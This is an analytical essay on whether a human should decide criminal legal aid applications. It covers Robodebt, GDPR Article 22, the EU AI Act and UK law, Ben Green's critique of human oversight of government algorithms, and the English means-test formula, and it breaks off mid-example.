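The argument that people can explain their decisions is strongest against predictive models and language models, which can't reliably supply the actual grounds for a decision. It is weaker against rule-based programs. A caseworker can explain that the March payslip was missing, which the applicant can then put right, but a rule-based program can also show which condition failed, sometimes more precisely than a hurried official. People can also reach a view quickly and find the reasons afterwards.

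If an official spent fifteen minutes on each of the 98,617 certificates that Irish judges granted in 2025, the work would take about 24,650 hours, or some 15 full-time posts at 1,650 hours a year. At an assumed staff cost of €40 an hour, each decision would cost €10, slightly less than the €12 per application that wrong grants would cost, on the earlier estimate, if an agency approved everybody unread. If each file took more than eighteen minutes, the human check would cost more than it saves. These sums are illustrative, but they suggest that money alone does not settle whether a human should decide every application.

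Delay is the more serious objection for an accused person, though it depends on how the scheme works. An Irish judge can decide while the applicant is in court, but a caseworker with a queue may take weeks. A rule that a person must decide every application therefore protects applicants only if the agency employs enough people to keep the queue short.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best-known example of what can happen when a government removes human checks. It was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, not to decide legal aid applications, and its software followed written rules instead of learning from data.

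Under the older procedure, staff compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with records from the tax office. Where the two differed, an officer investigated and could ask the employer for details. There were about 20,000 such interventions a year, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report on the scheme. With the new online system, the government expected about 783,000 in the financial year 2016–17, roughly 39 times as many.

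The government achieved this by leaving the investigation to the recipients. It sent them an automated notice of the discrepancy and asked them to explain it, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find the papers, the system took their annual income from the tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then calculated what they should have received in each fortnight and raised a debt for anything they had been paid above that.

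Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would treat her as having earned that amount in the fortnights for which she truthfully reported zero, and could demand that she repay benefits to which she was entitled.

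In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt calculated in this way had no proper legal basis. Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in June 2021. He found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023.

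Robodebt is strong evidence for keeping an officer who investigates each case, but much weaker evidence for adding one who only approves the result. The officers who used to contact employers could have discovered that the woman had been out of work. An officer who merely approved the averaged figure would have produced the same wrong debt, but more slowly. People in government had also chosen the averaging rule, although lawyers in the social services department had doubted its legality in 2014.

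The same problem could arise in legal aid. An agency that spread last year's wages evenly over twelve months could refuse an applicant who lost his job in the autumn and now has no income. He may simply believe that he earns too much, whereas a welfare recipient who gets a false debt notice at least knows that the government wants money and can dispute the figure.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

European data protection law provides part of the legal basis for requiring a human decision. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal of criminal legal aid clearly has such effects. The article applies to software that follows written rules as much as to machine learning, but the Dutch Board considers it inapplicable to its approval software.

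The article is worded as a person's right not to be subject to such a decision, but the Court of Justice of the European Union treats it as a ban that applies whether or not the person objects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if European or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. No contract is involved here, and an accused person who needs a lawyer can hardly give free consent to the body that pays for one, which leaves authorisation by law. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive information must meet stricter conditions, which matters when an applicant needs a lawyer because of a mental illness.

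National laws use this exception in different ways. Section 57 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 lifts the ban if legislation authorises or requires the decision and the person gets what they asked for. If the person doesn't get what they asked for, the organisation must also let them make representations, ask for human intervention and ask to appeal. Article 40 of the Dutch law that implements the GDPR lifts the ban for tasks in the public interest, provided the decision doesn't rely on profiling and the authority protects the person's interests. The Dutch Board might therefore have a defence even if a court decided that its approvals are solely automated.

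Article 22 does not require a state to have a person decide every application. The Irish provision even resembles the position that only approvals should be automated. Supporters of a human decision in every case have to argue that it is good policy or that other rules require it.

### A score that decides

An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by keeping a caseworker who formally decides on the basis of a score. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar arrangement on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit information company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and she wanted to know how the company had calculated it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but withheld the weight of each factor, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

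The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding on the contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's act counted as a decision, the applicant would not be fully protected. SCHUFA could decline to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score that it had not calculated.

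For legal aid, this means a caseworker's signature may not be enough. If an agency bought a risk score and its staff refused nearly everyone with a poor one, the score could count as the decision. The same might be true if an Irish judge routinely adopted a contribution calculated by software at the Legal Aid Board. The Court did not specify how often people must agree with a score before their reliance on it counts as strong. Agreement alone would also be a poor measure, since a careful reviewer will nearly always agree with a system that is nearly always right. The ruling concerned a private company that sells scores to others. Applying it to a score produced and used inside one public body would extend it further, although the worry about a gap in protection would be much the same.

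### What applicants can learn about the decision

When Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision, Article 15 entitles the person affected to meaningful information about the logic behind it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what this requires in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her as a poor credit risk.

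The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not use it. The Court suggested that telling her how a change in her data would have altered the result might be sufficient. If the company claimed that any of the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the regulator or the court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

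A legal aid applicant could use the same kind of explanation. If he learns that he would have been granted aid had his yearly income been €2,000 lower, he knows to check the income figure and may discover that the agency used someone else's. However, this right applies only to solely automated decisions. If the agency can show real human involvement, other rules govern what it must tell the applicant, such as the EU legal aid directive's requirement to give written notice of a refusal.

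That directive also requires member states to ensure that the competent authority decides on legal aid diligently and respects the rights of the defence. It doesn't expressly require a person to make the decision, but a lawyer could argue that a system which cannot consider an unusual circumstance has not decided diligently. An applicant in the Netherlands could make that argument, but one in Ireland could not, because Ireland is outside the directive.

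### Whether the AI Act covers legal aid

The EU's AI Act places duties on those who supply or use "high-risk" AI systems. It applies in Ireland and the Netherlands but not in the United Kingdom. The Act defines AI systems as those that infer from their input how to produce an output. The Irish law firm Matheson (2026) points out that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out operations under rules that people alone have defined.

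The Dutch approval software, as the Board describes it, is therefore probably outside the Act, as would be a program that averaged incomes as Robodebt did. Rule-based programs that reason from a store of encoded knowledge are harder to classify, because the same recital includes some of them. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude simple programs, so an applicant refused by a simple calculation would rely on it first.

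For machine-learning systems, the question is whether legal aid appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe these as benefits and services that people need to participate fully in society or to improve their standard of living. Recipients typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority.

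An accused person who can't pay for a lawyer fits that description well. However, the Commission doesn't mention legal aid among its examples, which are healthcare, social security and social services such as housing support. A government could argue that a defence lawyer protects the fairness of a trial, not the client's standard of living. No court has decided the point, but this seems the weaker reading, because the Commission presents its examples as illustrative and someone in prison can't participate fully in society.

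If point 5(a) applies, it still covers a machine-learning system that automates only approvals. The Commission also treats systems that grant benefits as high-risk, because the authority may later revoke or reclaim a benefit that was granted incorrectly. That could happen to a legal aid client whose income turns out to have been too high.

Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to the facts. In Ireland, where a judge grants legal aid, a tool that read the charge and advised the judge on the interests of justice test would fit this description. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a Commission information page, classes a system that recommends whether a court case is admissible as high-risk, even if court staff review the recommendation later. A recommendation on legal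 aid looks similar, though the page doesn't cover it.

Point 8(a) also covers systems used on a judicial authority's behalf. The Commission considers that a body acts on behalf of a public authority if the authority has asked that body to support its work in a specific case, as an Irish court would ask the Legal Aid Board to do under the proposed scheme. The Board's software might therefore fall under both points, while software used by a Dutch board, which makes its own decisions, would fall only under point 5(a).

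All of this relies on draft guidelines. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission has set no timetable for adopting them, and that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### When a supporting tool is exempt

Twiggs and Egleston may well be right that legal aid systems are high-risk, although the Act never names legal aid. Their suggestion that a tool might escape the high-risk category by only supporting human judgment is misleading. According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't affect whether a use belongs in Annex III, so a supplier can't exempt a system by requiring a person to take part.

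Exemption depends on the task. Under Article 6(3), a system escapes if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter, or prepares for an assessment. The supplier makes this judgment itself. The draft guidelines give examples from other public benefits that translate fairly directly to a legal aid office:

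| Tool in a legal aid office | Treatment of the closest example in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Translates an application | Exempt |
| Summarises documents that the caseworker must also review | Exempt |
| Writes up an interview at which the caseworker is present | Exempt if the caseworker can check the summary |
| Sends the application to the right team | Outside the high-risk use |
| Flags applications for closer investigation | High-risk |
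| Answers legal questions about one applicant's eligibility | High-risk |
| Recommends a grant or refusal | High-risk |

The Commission exempts translation because it considers the step unavoidable but not decisive. That is doubtful in criminal legal aid, because an applicant's own account may be the only evidence that he can't follow the proceedings, and a mistranslation could remove that evidence before a caseworker sees the file.

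Suppliers can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If translation, summary and recommendation tools together influence the decision, the Commission would assess them as one system. Profiling, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, isn't exempt either. Estimating from a person's circumstances whether he has hidden income is almost certainly profiling, though copying a wage from a payslip probably isn't.

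### What the AI Act requires

The Act allows high-risk systems to be used under certain conditions. Article 14 requires suppliers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a system's output when other available information shows it to be wrong), interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identifications, so one overseer would be enough in legal aid. The Act does not require that person to approve each decision beforehand.

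Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, a decision about them. A person in custody can use this notice only if it reaches them in a language they can read.

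Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must identify who could be harmed and how, describe the human oversight, and set out what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. A legal aid board that did this honestly would have to consider what happens to an applicant it wrongly refuses two days before a hearing.

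Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when a decision relies on the output of such a system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right goes further than the GDPR in that it applies even if a human took the decision. A refused applicant could therefore ask how much a caseworker relied on the system's recommendation.

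Twiggs and Egleston correctly outlined most of these safeguards, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. They also mentioned that a system could be assessed by an outside body before it goes into use. But for systems under points 5 and 8 of Annex III, the Act lets the supplier do the assessment itself, so an applicant cannot assume that an independent expert has examined the software.

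None of these safeguards will protect applicants soon. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) explains. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* on the legal blog datalawgy. A legal aid board that introduced a risk score in 2027 and did not change its design could have until August 2030 to comply. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties, but it depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

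### British law since February 2026

The United Kingdom has moved away from a general ban on solely automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the data protection lawyer Erskine-Fox, notes that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, describes the new model as "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy).

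The Legal Aid Agency's promise therefore goes further than the law now requires, and its notice still cites the replaced article. If the agency let software refuse applications, it would have to inform applicants about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. An accused person could then get a human decision only after being refused and only by asking for it, possibly without a lawyer's help. That could be too late for someone with a hearing the next day.

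Article 22B sets a stricter rule for decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data, such as health information. These decisions can't be solely automated unless certain conditions are met. For a public body like the agency, the relevant condition is that the law requires or authorises the decision and there is a substantial public interest in using the data. The rule would cover an interests of justice decision that considered an applicant's illness, but usually not a simple income calculation. The agency could argue that the law authorises every legal aid decision, since a statute requires the Director to make it. An applicant could reply that the statute authorises the Director to decide and doesn't mention automated decisions.

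These rules all depend on whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and requires organisations to consider how far they relied on profiling to reach it. It doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers may do so by regulation for particular kinds of decision. A future government could therefore decide whether a caseworker's quick approval counts.

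To try to fill the gap, the ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March 2026. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Wiggin reports that the ICO would read "decision" broadly. The ICO has published separate findings on recruitment, and a commentary on the website of the legal directory Chambers explains that, in that context, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. European regulators take a similar view in their Article 22 guidelines, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, and add that the person should consider all the relevant data.

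By that standard, a caseworker who has the payslips, the charge sheet and enough time is probably meaningfully involved, even if she usually agrees with the software, but one who sees only a recommendation and an approval button is not. In its draft impact assessment for the guidance, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. That evidence covers organisations in general, so it is only weak evidence about the Legal Aid Agency itself.

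### Delegation and discretion

English public law's rules about who may decide are much older than data protection law. If parliament gives a power to one official, that official can't pass it to someone else unless the law allows it. Courts accept that civil servants may act for a minister, a principle known from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 likewise allows the Director of Legal Aid Casework to authorise other persons and their employees to act, but a program is neither a person nor an employee.

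Parliament has expressly allowed computers to make certain benefit decisions, under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, if an official is responsible for the computer's operation. The legal aid provisions of the 2012 Act contain no such authorisation. An agency could still argue that its software is merely a tool through which the Director acts, and this might succeed for a simple income limit. The argument is much less convincing for a model used to assess whether a defendant needs a lawyer.

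In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian appeal court considered whether an agency can make a decision when no official has made up their mind. The tax office had sent Mr Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the office later demanded interest. Two of the three judges held that the office had not decided to waive it, because a decision required a mental process and no official had gone through one. The third judge disagreed and thought the law should adapt to the way agencies now work.

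The ruling doesn't bind British or Irish courts, but it shows that the absence of a human decision can also harm someone who was told of a favourable outcome. If a court took the same view of automatic legal aid grants, an agency might later claim that a certificate had never been valid. A clear statutory provision for automatic grants would remove that risk just as effectively as a human decision would.

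The rule against fettering discretion prevents officials from applying a policy so rigidly that they refuse to consider exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a company sought investment grants for gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, but the Board had a policy of refusing grants for items under £25. The House of Lords allowed the policy because the Board had remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A legal aid agency can use software to apply a general policy where the statute leaves it discretion, but someone must be able to consider an argument for an exception. The rule does not apply where regulations fix an income limit and leave no discretion.

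An official can also fail to decide by always following someone else. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to extract gravel because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister withdrew an objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that belonged to the housing minister. A caseworker who treats every recommendation from a program as final does something similar, and a refused applicant could argue that the same principle applies to software.

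These rules provide for a person with the authority to intervene, and sometimes for a right to learn what part the software played, but they don't guarantee a correct decision. If a false match has put another man's salary in an applicant's file, a trained caseworker with the power to reject the software's recommendation may still refuse him legal aid. She has made a real decision within her powers and can explain her reason, but the applicant goes to court without the lawyer he was entitled to.

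## The case against relying on human review as the safeguard

A caseworker with the legal power to overrule software may still not notice when it is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines laws that rely on people to catch such errors. He argues that people can't reliably do what these laws ask, and that requiring a reviewer makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems.

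Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment on a single output when the system produces it, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. He wants more public scrutiny and monitoring of systems as a whole.

### What governments ask of reviewers

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare.

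Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that this restriction doesn't affect most high-stakes public systems, because a person already makes the final decision in them. Green adds that an agency can avoid the restriction in other systems by adding a reviewer in name only. Twelve of these documents let people ask for human intervention after the decision, but someone already harmed by it has to know about that right and use it.

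Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a reviewer does anything. In a letter before legal action published by the Public Law Project (2024), a claimant disputed the British government's statement that staff are involved before decisions are made on universal credit payments. The claimant argued that officials had suspended too many payments for caseworkers to have been meaningfully involved. This is an allegation about welfare benefits, not a court's finding, but an applicant refused legal aid would have to rely on similarly indirect evidence.

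Another 14 documents stress that officials can override the system's recommendation. Green replies, based mainly on experiments, that people often do so in the wrong cases. He also cites London police officers, who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges, who overrode recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people. But in one study he cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors.

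The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. They generally expect reviewers to have the authority to disagree, to understand the system and to consider all the relevant information. Green answers that most reviewers in high-stakes settings already have this authority, that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong outputs, and that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

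He sees a deeper difficulty in the task itself, because judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one. An agency adopts a system expecting it to predict better than its staff can, and then asks the same staff to find the system's mistakes.

This reasoning applies only partly to legal aid. A judge who sees a risk score can't check whether the defendant will be arrested again, whereas a caseworker can compare an income figure with the payslips. Green's argument is therefore stronger against a model that estimates who needs a lawyer than against a program that adds up wages, provided the caseworker has the payslips and the time to read them.

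### How a reviewer can make a bad system acceptable

In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court knew about concerns over errors and bias and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

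Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use a score that may not change any. He adds that a court unwilling to allow the tool without a judge's oversight had little evidence that the oversight made it safe.

The Austrian employment service described its software for helping decide what support jobseekers receive as objective and precise. When critics pointed to the software's limits, the service called the output a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. A legal aid authority could likewise promise savings from a model's accuracy, then answer complaints about wrong refusals by saying that caseworkers review the model's output. Parliament and applicants could not judge that answer unless someone measured how many of the model's mistakes caseworkers correct.

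Even perfect review would not prevent some harms. A caseworker who corrects every wrong recommendation still can't help an applicant who has already disclosed his defence in a free-text answer. Green would have the authority first decide whether to collect such answers, then design any review.

### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone". A human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the organisation behind it, just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

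Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green doesn't excuse the officers, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

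In England and Wales, the law makes the Director of Legal Aid Casework responsible for legal aid decisions. The Legal Aid Agency's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* confirms that the Director is also the agency's chief executive. But if software recommended a wrong refusal and a caseworker accepted it, an inquiry could easily stop at her failure to check the file, even though it matters just as much who set her caseload and who decided what the software would show her.

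The Dutch Board avoids part of this problem by leaving its own software's mistakes out of a law firm's error rate when it audits the firm. An authority could likewise record its caseworkers' errors separately from those that began in the software.

### When review becomes routine approval

Caseload targets are the most obvious pressure on a reviewer. The Legal Aid Agency aims to process 90% of criminal applications within two working days. It reported 100% in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020–21* (2021) and again in 2024–25. Speed protects an accused person with an upcoming hearing, and the figures don't show that staff hurry their decisions. But the agency's published error rate covers wrong payments, so it is unlikely to reveal wrong refusals by caseworkers working too fast.

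A target can also limit how often reviewers can disagree with the software. A caseworker might have seven hours to review 60 recommendations. Agreeing takes her six minutes, but disagreeing takes 26, because she has to write down her reasons and get a supervisor's approval. If she agreed every time, she would have an hour left, which is enough to disagree three times instead. If the software were wrong in six of the 60 files, she could meet the target only by letting at least three mistakes through.

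Green says researchers should test safeguards such as requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, since these might prevent careless ones. These requirements could also discourage justified overrides. An agency could reduce that risk by requiring written reasons for every refusal, whether or not the software recommended it.

Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the software, such as the payslips behind an income figure. Gill's *Digitisation in the public sector* offers some examples from interviews with trade unions and workplace representatives in late 2022. One person who advised magistrates said that what they entered in a computer system was sometimes different from what arrived. Others described systems that staff had to override by hand, and new recruits who made mistakes because they hadn't yet learned where the systems failed. Training was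 mostly by online video. The interviews don't show how common these problems were, and unions have an interest in reporting them, but the interviewees had direct experience of the work.

Article 14 of the AI Act makes the supplier responsible for helping reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but the supplier doesn't control all of its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that these causes include organisation and motivation, which are largely up to the agency using the system. For example, the supplier can add an on-screen warning, but the agency decides how much time caseworkers have for each file.

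### The Legal Aid Agency's payment system

The closest workplace example is about paying lawyers rather than deciding who gets one. In *What happens when workers are ignored during digital transformation?*, Connected by Data, which promotes public involvement in decisions about data, reports that in 2016 the Legal Aid Agency introduced CCMS, a system that partly automated the assessment of barristers' claims. The organisation says the system accepted some claims without question and had an error rate of 19% "at one point", compared with 3% for caseworkers. The agency had to deal with overpayments, audits and corrections.

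Staff gave a similar account of their working conditions. They found the system cumbersome, complained about a lack of training, and felt that managers had imposed it without consulting them and had set unrealistic productivity targets. An agency employee and union representative said managers in many workplaces introduce systems without understanding the daily work.

The case is relevant because the same caseworkers can assess both applicants' eligibility and lawyers' claims, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Role Profile* for the job. However, CCMS is mainly a civil legal aid system. The Law Gazette described it as a way to submit civil applications, and advocates defending criminal cases had a separate online service for their fees. The case is therefore not direct evidence about criminal legal aid, even about payments to lawyers.

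The 19% figure is also hard to interpret. Connected by Data gives no date or origin for it, and doesn't say whether it is a share of claims or of money. In its 2020–21 accounts, the agency estimated a net error of 0.89% of its spending, or £13.3 million, with a 95% confidence range of 0.63% to 1.16%. Both figures could be right, because the agency's estimate covers all legal aid spending. Even within a single type of claim, if 19% of claims were wrong by an average of 5% of their value, the error would be just under 1% of the money.

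The agency's account supports some but not all of the complaints about CCMS. The agency recorded significant outages that raised concerns about operations and staff morale, and began to monitor the system as a separate risk. In the Ministry of Justice's *We have a lot of work to do!* (2022), a senior digital manager who had spent time with agency staff wrote that "we need our legacy technology to work better". Yet in the agency's October 2020 staff survey, 83% said they had the tools to do their job effectively. The survey covered the whole agency, so this result may hide problems among the people who used CCMS most.

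Lawyers had warned about CCMS, the agency's online system, before its use became compulsory. Catherine Baksi, a legal journalist, reported that the Association of Costs Lawyers, whose members deal with legal bills, accused the agency of "institutional denial". The association found that CCMS often did not follow case law or even the agency's own contract with legal aid firms. The Legal Action Group's *CCMS despair at a system unfit for purpose* recounts that the system nevertheless won a Civil Service award in November 2016. Within weeks the agency was apologising on Twitter for error notices.

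On the reported figures, caseworkers were far more accurate than the software, and the trouble arose partly because the software approved claims that nobody questioned. The case therefore gives some support to people who want a human decision in every application. It does not show that caseworkers overlooked mistakes the software showed them, but it does support Green on a different point, that an agency should find out how software and staff perform together before it depends on them.

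### What can be said for imperfect review

If software wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 applicants and caseworkers correct 12 of those refusals, 12 people get a lawyer they would otherwise have gone without. A reviewer can be well worth having even if she misses most mistakes, as long as she doesn't introduce too many of her own.

Green would also keep the reviewer, but he is more concerned with what the agency would have done if it couldn't have promised a review. If caseworkers without the software would have wrongly refused 20 people, then the reviewed software, which still wrongly refuses 28, is worse than the old system. Both arguments can be correct because they compare the reviewed software with different alternatives. An agency that already uses the software should keep its reviewers, but one still deciding whether to adopt it needs to know how its staff perform without it.

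That comparison may favour the software, because officials also make mistakes. In Northern Ireland, the official error rate for legal aid was 4.3% in 2021 and about 15% the year before, according to Criminal Justice Inspection Northern Ireland's *An Inspection of Criminal Legal Aid Processing* (2022). These overall rates don't show how many applicants were wrongly refused. Green accepts that algorithms can predict some things better than officials do, and he would let a reliable system make certain decisions alone.

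Another reply is that governments can place duties on agencies as well as on individual reviewers. The final AI Act, adopted after Green's survey, does this, which answers part of his criticism. But the Act's fundamental rights assessment only requires a public body to describe its human oversight, not to prove that it works, and the public has no vote on the result.

### Green's alternative and later proposals

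Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it. An agency would first ask whether any use of the system is acceptable, since he would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they became. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the system. Trust here depends on published tests of accuracy and fairness for the specific task, and the standard rises with the harm that a mistake could do. Green combines the two considerations as follows:

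| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| System is less trustworthy | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| System is more trustworthy | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

For legal aid, Green's approach might let a program refuse applicants without a caseworker if the income limit is fixed and the program applies it very reliably. The other two positions rule this out. An exceptional-circumstances test would fall in the right-hand column, where people decide by default. Because a wrong refusal does serious harm, the program would have to meet a demanding standard, though Green doesn't say how demanding.

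If officials are to work with software, the agency must also test the two together. Green suggests experiments with members of the public first, because they are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency would publish its case for using the system and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, city departments need the council's consent, given after a public meeting, to use surveillance technology. Ordinary people rarely follow such procedures, so defence lawyers and charities would probably have to speak for people who may one day need legal aid.

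British unions want staff to have a say as well. Gill's report proposes an advisory board for each public digital project, with equal numbers of union representatives, managers, developers, suppliers and members of the public. After launch, a permanent body would approve technical changes and handle complaints from staff and the public. The civil service union PCS has a model agreement that lets employers introduce new AI systems only after consulting and reaching agreement with the union. The TUC (2025), the federation of British unions, included AI regulation and stronger workers' rights in its August 2025 strategy. Caseworkers know where systems fail, but their interests can differ from those of applicants, particularly if faster decisions would mean fewer jobs.

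POST's *Digital Transformation in Government* (2025), a briefing from the UK parliament's science and technology office, accompanies a checklist of questions that MPs can use to examine government projects. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the AI Act to refer to current research on automation bias, so that suppliers and agencies can't rely on outdated assumptions about what reviewers notice. Of the recent proposals, the Law Society's proposed boundaries for agentic AI are closest to Green's idea of banning some uses outright.

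### What a legal aid authority would have to do before launch

Under Green's approach, an authority that wants software to recommend grants and refusals to caseworkers would first explain in writing which part of the decision the software handles and why that part needs little discretion.

The legal aid agency would then run the software on past applications. Experienced defence lawyers would have to decide those cases again, because the original refusals may have been wrong. The agency should report wrong refusals separately from wrong grants, and show how the software performs for applicants who have irregular incomes or use an interpreter.

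The next test would give caseworkers their normal caseload and the screens they would use in practice. Some would decide without the software, and the others would see its recommendations, including wrong ones inserted by the testers. If the second group corrected 70 of 100 wrong refusals, the true detection rate would probably be between about 61% and 79%, assuming the files were independent of one another. The authority should set the pass mark beforehand so that it can't settle for whatever result it gets. If caseworkers did worse with the software than without it, the authority should not use the recommendations.

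The authority would also have to commit to keeping the test conditions once the system is live. If caseworkers had 15 minutes per file in the test but six after launch, the result would be weak evidence of how the live system performs. A named senior official should be responsible for the caseload and screen design, and caseworkers should be able to correct a recommendation without falling behind on their targets.

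Finally, the authority would publish the results, seek approval from parliament or another accountable body, and explain how it will monitor the caseworkers' corrections. Green doesn't specify when an agency should stop using a system, so the authority would have to set its own limit. For example, caseworkers could go back to deciding without recommendations if the rate of wrong refusals rose above a set level.

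## Whether eligibility can be computed

Green would let a reliable program apply a fixed income limit without a caseworker. England and Wales have such a limit, and the calculation takes only a few lines, but finding the right figures to put into it is harder. The interests of justice test involves hardly any arithmetic, and for much of it an official must predict how a trial would go.

### The means test formula

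In the magistrates' courts, applicants under 18 pass the means test automatically. So does anyone who receives universal credit or one of four other benefits, or whose partner does. Everyone else goes through a calculation with up to two steps, set out in the Legal Aid Agency's *Criminal Legal Aid Manual* (2026). The first step adjusts income for the size of the household:

adjusted income = gross household income ÷ weighting

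The weighting is 1 for the applicant, plus 0.64 for a partner and between 0.15 and 0.59 for each child, depending on age. An applicant with an adjusted income below £12,475 passes, and one above £22,325 fails. Anyone in between goes to the second step:

disposable income = gross household income − (£5,676 × weighting) − allowable outgoings

The £5,676 is a yearly allowance for food, clothing, fuel and other living costs. The allowable outgoings are tax, National Insurance, housing, childcare and maintenance. An applicant with a disposable income of £3,398 or less passes. In the Crown Court, defendants with a higher disposable income, up to a limit of £37,500, can still get legal aid if they pay a contribution.

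Even these rules leave one case unclear. Under the manual, an applicant with an adjusted income of exactly £22,325 goes to the second step, but the government's web page *Criminal legal aid: means testing* lists that figure as "not funded". Hardly anyone will have exactly this income, but a program must handle it one way or the other, so its designers would have to check the regulations.

### One household, four results

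Suppose a warehouse worker lives with his partner and their son, who will be nine on his next birthday. The worker's latest monthly payslip shows £2,000 before tax, which makes £24,000 a year. His partner has £10,000 a year from part-time work and child benefit. The couple pay £16,500 a year in rent and council tax, and he pays about £3,200 in tax and National Insurance. Neither receives universal credit.

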